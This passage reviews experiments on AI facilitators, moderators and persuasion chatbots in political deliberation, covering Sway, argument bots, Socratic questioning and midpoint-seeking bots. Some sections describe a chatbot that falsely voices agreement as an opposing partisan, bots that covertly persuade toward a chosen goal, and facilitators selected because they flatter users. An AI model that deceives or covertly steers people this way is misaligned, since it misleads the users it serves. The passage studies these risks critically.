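Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten discussions. They conclude that statements the agents recognize as their own tend to be less specific about what anyone should do. Two language models judged the statements, and the evidence for this trade-off depends heavily on which one is right. The table shows how often each judge rated a statement as representing an agent's user better than a simple AI summary did, and how actionable each judge rated the statement, from 1 to 5.

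| | Schulze winner | Single model told to be specific |
|---|---|---|
| More representative, GPT judge | 62% | 26% |
| More representative, Claude judge | 93% | 87% |
| Actionable, GPT judge | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Actionable, Claude judge | 1.5 | 2.9 |

According to the Claude judge, the specific statement was much more actionable and almost as representative. Asking the users would be a better way to settle the question.

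Even an accurate agent can't fully replace its user, because one purpose of deliberation is to change the people who take part, and Habermolt's users are mostly absent from it. A user might reconsider after reading the winning statement, but the platform has no way to determine whether a later change of mind came from the deliberation or from something else.

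## AI facilitators and moderators inside a conversation

Unlike the Habermas Machine, whose users never talk to each other, an AI facilitator or moderator works during a conversation, so it can affect who speaks, how they phrase things and whether they leave with any respect for each other. Its designer can choose a process objective, which concerns the conversation itself (keeping it civil, for example), or an outcome objective, which concerns what participants think and feel afterward. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

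### Process and outcome objectives

In this table, the first four objectives concern process and the last three concern outcomes.

| Objective | What the system observes | What it can do | How the score can improve without the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speaking time | Messages or words per person | Invite quiet members to speak | Quiet members type "I agree" when prompted |
| Civility | A classifier's score for each message | Suggest rewordings, block insults | Angry people give up and leave |
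| Range of arguments | Arguments raised so far | Introduce a missing argument | People mention an argument without considering it |
| Feeling heard | Signs of acknowledgment, survey answers | Summarize someone's view, suggest a reply that restates it | People get polite replies but no influence |
| Agreement | Votes or stated preferences | Point out overlap, propose a compromise | The minority gives in |
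| Warmer feelings | Survey answers | Soften the tone, mention shared values | The group avoids the subject that divides it |
| Moderate positions | Answers on a scale | Argue against strong views | People choose the middle answer to end the argument |

Software can count words or score tone after every message, so it can work toward a process objective during the conversation. It can rarely measure an outcome in time to react, so a facilitator designed to promote warmer feelings has to rely on a proxy such as polite language.

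Civility is the easiest of these objectives to achieve in the wrong way. Suppose ten residents discuss a new police station, and two of them write angrily about how officers have treated them. If the software blocks their messages until they give up, the hostility score falls almost to zero, and the other eight may find the discussion pleasant. To notice the problem, the designer would also have to track who had stopped writing.

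### Suggested rewordings

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of AI help in live political conversation. In October 2022, the researchers recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In the treated pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. At every other turn, the assistant offered three rewordings of their draft message. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

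Most of the benefit went to the partner, who received the messages. Partners of people who got at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to listen to and respect political opponents in general. In chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, this difference was about 6 points. People who used the assistant also became more respectful of opponents, but did not rate the conversation higher. The assistant did not change anyone's views on guns, which was what the researchers wanted. Nearly three months later, they found no remaining effects.

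The 6-point figure applies to a minority of participants, since 44% were in chats that ran to full length. It is also unclear how often people accepted the suggested rewordings. The paper reports 1,798 acceptances out of 2,742 suggestions, but elsewhere it reports that rewordings replaced only 899 messages, exactly half as many.

The experiment also leaves open how much feeling heard is worth, since someone could send "I can see you care a lot about this issue" with one click, without having thought about the partner's view. People who used the assistant did come to respect their opponents more, which is some evidence that the words were not completely empty.

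### Adding missing arguments

A facilitator can also raise arguments that participants have missed. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom to discuss for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, their ArgumentBot compared the chat with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts, picked a missing one at random, and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

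In the first trial, which had 1,786 participants, groups without the bot raised 14.7 different arguments on average and groups with it raised 16.2. In the second, with 2,611 participants, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on how the researchers labeled it. The bot did best under the name "Alex (Moderator)".

These counts leave out the bot's own messages but include people's replies to it. Since the bot supplied three arguments per discussion and the groups raised at most two more than usual, the whole increase could come from people answering the bot. That would still widen the discussion, but it would not mean that the bot prompted people to come up with their own ideas.

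Participants noticed more new arguments but did not feel better represented. In the second trial, ratings of how well the discussion represented people's views fell by 0.15 to 0.19 SD in three of the four versions. People also felt they had less opportunity to contribute. Vuk and colleagues suggest that ten minutes was too short and that the bot's arguments were often barely relevant to the discussion. Ranking the missing arguments by relevance to the latest messages, instead of choosing one at random, might help. The bot's list contained mainstream and expert arguments, so people with unusual views could not expect it to raise those views.

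Vuk and colleagues report that the bot had no effect on how evenly people participated, but their measure could not have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average. That ratio averages 1 in every group, whether everyone speaks equally or one person dominates, so comparing its average between conditions does not measure balance.

### Facilitators that change the decision

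A later experiment measured participation properly and checked whether facilitation changed what groups decided. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people had five minutes to discuss how to divide a budget among three charities. The 879 participants' answers determined the split of a real $7,200 donation, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the split.

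The main study had 675 participants. Each group completed one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarized, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as premature agreement and responded with questions. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. The typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first-round discussion, which left little room for improvement. The hiring groups, which a facilitator did help, had more room to improve.

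Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated rounds, and many said that the facilitator had included everyone. In the transcripts, however, participation was about as uneven with a facilitator as without one. The variance in messages per person was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with one that summarized and 2.1 with one that asked questions. People wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and the summarizing facilitator wrote more words per round (186) than the three participants combined (128).

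The facilitators also affected where the money went. Compared with rounds without a facilitator, the Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with summaries and 5.5 points lower with questions. Parisi and colleagues noticed that the facilitators often restated unusual proposals, which may have made one person's suggestion look like the group's starting point. This could explain how a summary changes a decision, but not why this charity received a smaller share.

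The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. Members of the same group usually ended with similar answers, so if the test treated them as independent, it also overstated the evidence. But other research makes the general concern more plausible. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, although nobody had designed them to persuade. Tests of a summarizing facilitator should therefore compare what groups decide with and without it, because an agreement score would not detect a shift that affects everyone equally.

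### Socratic questions

A Socratic chatbot asks people to give reasons for their position instead of adding arguments of its own. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, tests this approach in two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. It compares the Socratic chatbot with reflective writing, an AI that helps people regulate their emotions, and an AI that only corrects grammar.

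In the first experiment, the Socratic chatbot moderated extreme positions on gun restrictions related to mental health more than the alternatives did. The second experiment compared it with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. The chatbot led people with extreme views to moderate them, give more to causes across party lines and endorse fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest for abortion, the issue on which the parties had initially agreed most. They were also concentrated among people who began with little confidence in their views and people who seldom talked to the other side. The results after a month were mixed, and there was little spillover to other issues.

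The paper's abstract gives no effect sizes, so these results can't be compared with those of other methods. The comparison groups are a strength because people in them also spent time writing about politics. The text analysis suggests that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, and that the quality of their arguments did not improve. If so, a system that ranked its questions by how much they improved people's reasoning might have the wrong objective.

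This chatbot used a facilitator's method, but the experiments judged it by an outcome, whether participants became more moderate. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, but this doesn't rule out influence they didn't notice. The method has also been used outside experiments. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that Washington, D.C. used the platform in city proceedings in July 2025.

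### What is known about Sway

Sway, a chat platform for university students, combines several of these techniques. Its creators, the philosophers Cullen and DiBella, explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that it pairs students who disagree about a topic their instructor has chosen. An AI called Guide joins each chat to ask questions, point out assumptions and calm the discussion. When a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a rewording. Students can dismiss the suggestion, but if they do, Guide steps in.

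Most of the published figures come from the platform's developers. Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open inquiry at universities, helped develop the platform. Its leaflet *Sway* draws on more than 10,000 pairs of opinions from before and after a chat. Of the students who started at either end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view, and the total share of extreme answers fell by 23%.

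The first figure is weak evidence. A student who answers 7 on a seven-point scale can only stay there or become more moderate, so even careless answers would produce some moderation. The second figure is harder to explain that way, because chance should move some students toward the ends of the scale too. But Sway uses the first answers to choose the pairs, which can produce some change by itself, and there is no comparison group. Even if the whole change is real, it may come from meeting a classmate who disagrees rather than from Guide.

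In the closest thing to a controlled result, more than 600 politically diverse Americans read real Sway transcripts and saw no bias toward either side, but did notice bias when researchers had added it. This supports the claim that Guide appears neutral. Cullen and DiBella also describe their earlier studies of cross-party discussion as strong initial evidence, but don't give the results. *Now I Want to Listen More*, an instructor's account of using Sway in gender courses, can suggest how to use the platform but can't establish how large its effect is.

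Sway could settle the question fairly easily by randomly giving some pairs Guide and the rewordings, others only the rewordings, and others a plain chat. If students in all three groups moderated their views equally, the change would be due to the pairing.

### Chatbots that argue for the middle

A chatbot that tries to change one person's opinion has a different objective from a facilitator, even if its maker also describes the aim as reducing polarization. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) instructed GPT-4o to move people toward the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, 811 Americans said how much the United States should support Ukraine, could talk with a chatbot for six minutes, and then answered again. Nobody in the study started at the midpoint. The chatbot had each person's first answer and fact-checked arguments against either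 side.

It moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control chatbot did, out of a maximum distance of 3, although most people did not change their answer. The effect was still significant a month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. The control chatbot was not quite neutral, because Walter had told it to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. This could exaggerate the difference, though the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group.

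The bot changed people's positions more than their feelings. People said they understood their opponents better, but they did not feel significantly warmer toward them or think they shared more moral values with them.

In the second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a page of the same arguments and with human persuaders who could earn $1 by succeeding. None of the three worked significantly better than the others. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but learning something new predicted whether they changed their minds, and enjoyment did not. Argyle et al. (2025) similarly found that tailoring political arguments to the individual added little to a generic message. Walter's immigration experiment had no untreated group, so some of the change in opinion might have happened anyway.

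The main objection is that the bot persuades people toward a goal someone else has chosen. The midpoint also depends on how the researcher writes the scale. For Ukraine, it was "keep the current level of support", so the bot in effect defended existing policy. On a scale from current support to a full military alliance, the same instructions would have produced arguments for more support. If people who are denied the vote were campaigning for it, the midpoint might be a vote in local elections only, and the bot would try to persuade them to settle for that.

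The same software could also argue for an extreme. Someone could make it argue for a party's platform instead of "the midpoint" by changing one line of its instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

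Walter responds that public institutions could offer such bots as civic education. This seems acceptable if people choose to use one and know what it is designed to do, much as they know what to expect from an opinion column. Such a bot is much harder to defend inside a facilitator that people believe is neutral. If a page of text works about as well, an institution should prefer the text, because anyone can read it and check the arguments.

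### How tone and role change the result

Two chatbots with the same objective can affect people differently. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 Americans chatted with a bot. In most groups, the bot argued against the participant's most extreme political view. A firm bot and a bot that listened and asked questions each moderated people's positions by just under 0.3 SD, compared with a friendly chat about firefighters.

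Tone did affect feelings toward people on the other side. In the first experiment, people who talked to a bot that acknowledged their views were 0.55 SD warmer than people who talked to the firm one. But they were no warmer than people who had talked about firefighters, so the firm bot seems to have made people colder. A designer who checked only whether opinions had moderated would have judged the two tones equally good.

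The side a person argues also matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own position, with a chatbot or in an essay. Among chatbot users, the gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed shrank more when they argued their own side (by 0.21 SD), probably because the bot then supplied the opposing arguments. Classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate would work better.

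For people who had to argue the other side, a collaborative discussion worked better than a debate. Talking with the chatbot did not help them more than writing an essay did, and they reported less empathy in the moment. When people argued their own side with the chatbot, their support for democratic norms fell compared with that of the essay writers. The essay groups had only 58 people in total, so comparisons with them are rough.

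A chatbot can also play a member of a party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of either party. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant had picked. The table uses the chatbot that shared the participant's party and agreed with them as the baseline for the other three combinations. Changes in the first three columns are in degrees on the feeling thermometer, and satisfaction is on a scale from 1 to 5.

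| Chatbot's role | Gap between parties | Warmth toward other party | Warmth toward own party | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | +4.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | No significant change | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | +2.3 | No significant change | −0.7 |

Of the first two roles, the opponent who agreed narrowed the gap mainly by making people like the other party more, while the ally who disagreed did so mainly by making them like their own party less. The third result disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Participants' own opinions did not shift in any group.

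The best result, 4.3 degrees of extra warmth, is a little below the average for one-off treatments. As with those treatments, none of the effects on feelings remained after at least four weeks. Every group had a political chat, so if chatting with an agreeable ally makes people more partisan, the comparison overstates the effect.

The agreeable opponent also raises a problem of honesty, because it adopted whatever position the participant held, however rare that position is among the other party's real supporters. A participant could like the party more because of a false impression of it. A public service would do better to show people real opponents who agree with them, where such people exist.

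### Blocking messages

Experiments on AI in live conversation have mostly tested software that adds or rewords messages, and there is much less evidence on software that blocks them. According to Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*, Sway blocks slurs, personal attacks and insults, and suggests rewording messages with milder problems. The leaflet reports that Sway flagged fewer than 0.4% of more than 250,000 messages. Students may behave well because they know the software checks their messages, or because they are talking to a classmate for a course. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the blocking contributes to their good behavior.

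When abuse is this rare, even an accurate classifier will block more harmless messages than abusive ones. Suppose 50 of 10,000 messages are abusive. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest blocks 45 abusive messages and about 100 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless.

Mistakes also do more damage in a conversation than in a feed. A feed can move a doubtful post down, but a chat message is either delivered or blocked, and if it is blocked, the partner may think the writer has nothing to say. Sway's gradual approach is sensible for this reason. Software can suggest a rewording in uncertain cases, bring in a facilitator if the writer declines, and block only clear abuse. The writer should always learn that a message was blocked and be able to challenge the decision.

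### Whether people accept AI in these roles

People may react differently to the idea of an AI facilitator than to a real one. Vuk and colleagues cite *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, a 2025 survey experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch. It used hypothetical scenarios and found an "AI penalty", meaning that people viewed discussions more negatively when AI was involved. In Vuk and colleagues' own trials, telling participants that the bot was an AI did not significantly change the number of arguments, how represented participants felt or any other main result.

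These findings are compatible. Everyone in the trials had already agreed to take part and was being paid, so people who dislike the idea of AI in politics may have stayed away. In a public consultation, their absence would make the group less representative from the start. Testing a label on volunteers can't show whether the "new deliberative divide" in the survey's subtitle would appear. An organizer could find out by mentioning the AI in a random subset of invitations and comparing who accepts.

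Apparent political bias is a separate risk. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when participants had reason to see it as politically biased. Politicians increasingly portray AI systems as partisan, according to the paper, so a facilitator could lose one side's trust without changing. Of more than 3,500 students surveyed about Guide, 87% said it treated both sides with equal respect, but the students used it for a course, and the high ratings may not hold during an election campaign.

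Some teachers raise objections that user surveys can't settle. In comments under Cullen and DiBella's article, one argues that people should do the facilitating and that practice in text chats won't prepare students for disagreement in person. Cullen replies that paying assistants for one of his courses cost about $40,000, so for most large classes the realistic alternative to AI is no facilitation. That argument is good where money is short, but weaker for a parliament or a citizens' assembly that can afford trained facilitators.

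Acceptance is also a poor objective. People in the charity experiment preferred facilitators that did not increase agreement or balance participation. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the moderating chatbot less than the one that validated them, and Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with an ally who agreed. A company that chose facilitators by user ratings would probably pick one that flatters users.

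### From feeds to conversations

Ranking feeds by engagement has much the same problem. The distinction between opinions and feelings also applies here, since Walter's chatbot made positions more moderate without making feelings warmer. The warmth gap is also ambiguous here, since it narrowed for different reasons in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

The main advantage of feeds is that a new ranking can stay on, which is hard to reproduce in a conversation because it ends. In these experiments, the effects on feelings were gone when researchers checked one to three months later, though effects on opinions lasted better in Walter's first experiment. Regular use, such as weekly discussions in a course, might maintain an effect, but repeated treatments outside feeds have had disappointing results.

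A facilitator could also use cross-group approval to decide what to say in a conversation, though these experiments did not test this. It could choose the summary or question that it predicts both sides would accept as fair, rather than one that a model rates as helpful, and then ask both sides whether they do. This might have exposed summaries that favored one person's proposal. But it could also make the facilitator avoid every difficult question.

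The effects of hiding toxic material are also uncertain. Hiding toxic posts on Facebook and Twitter made people's other posts calmer, and blocking toxic messages in a group chat might have the same effect. But a participant who can see that the software has blocked someone might become angrier. Testing this would require randomly assigning whole groups to blocking, rewording or no moderation, and following up with the people who leave.
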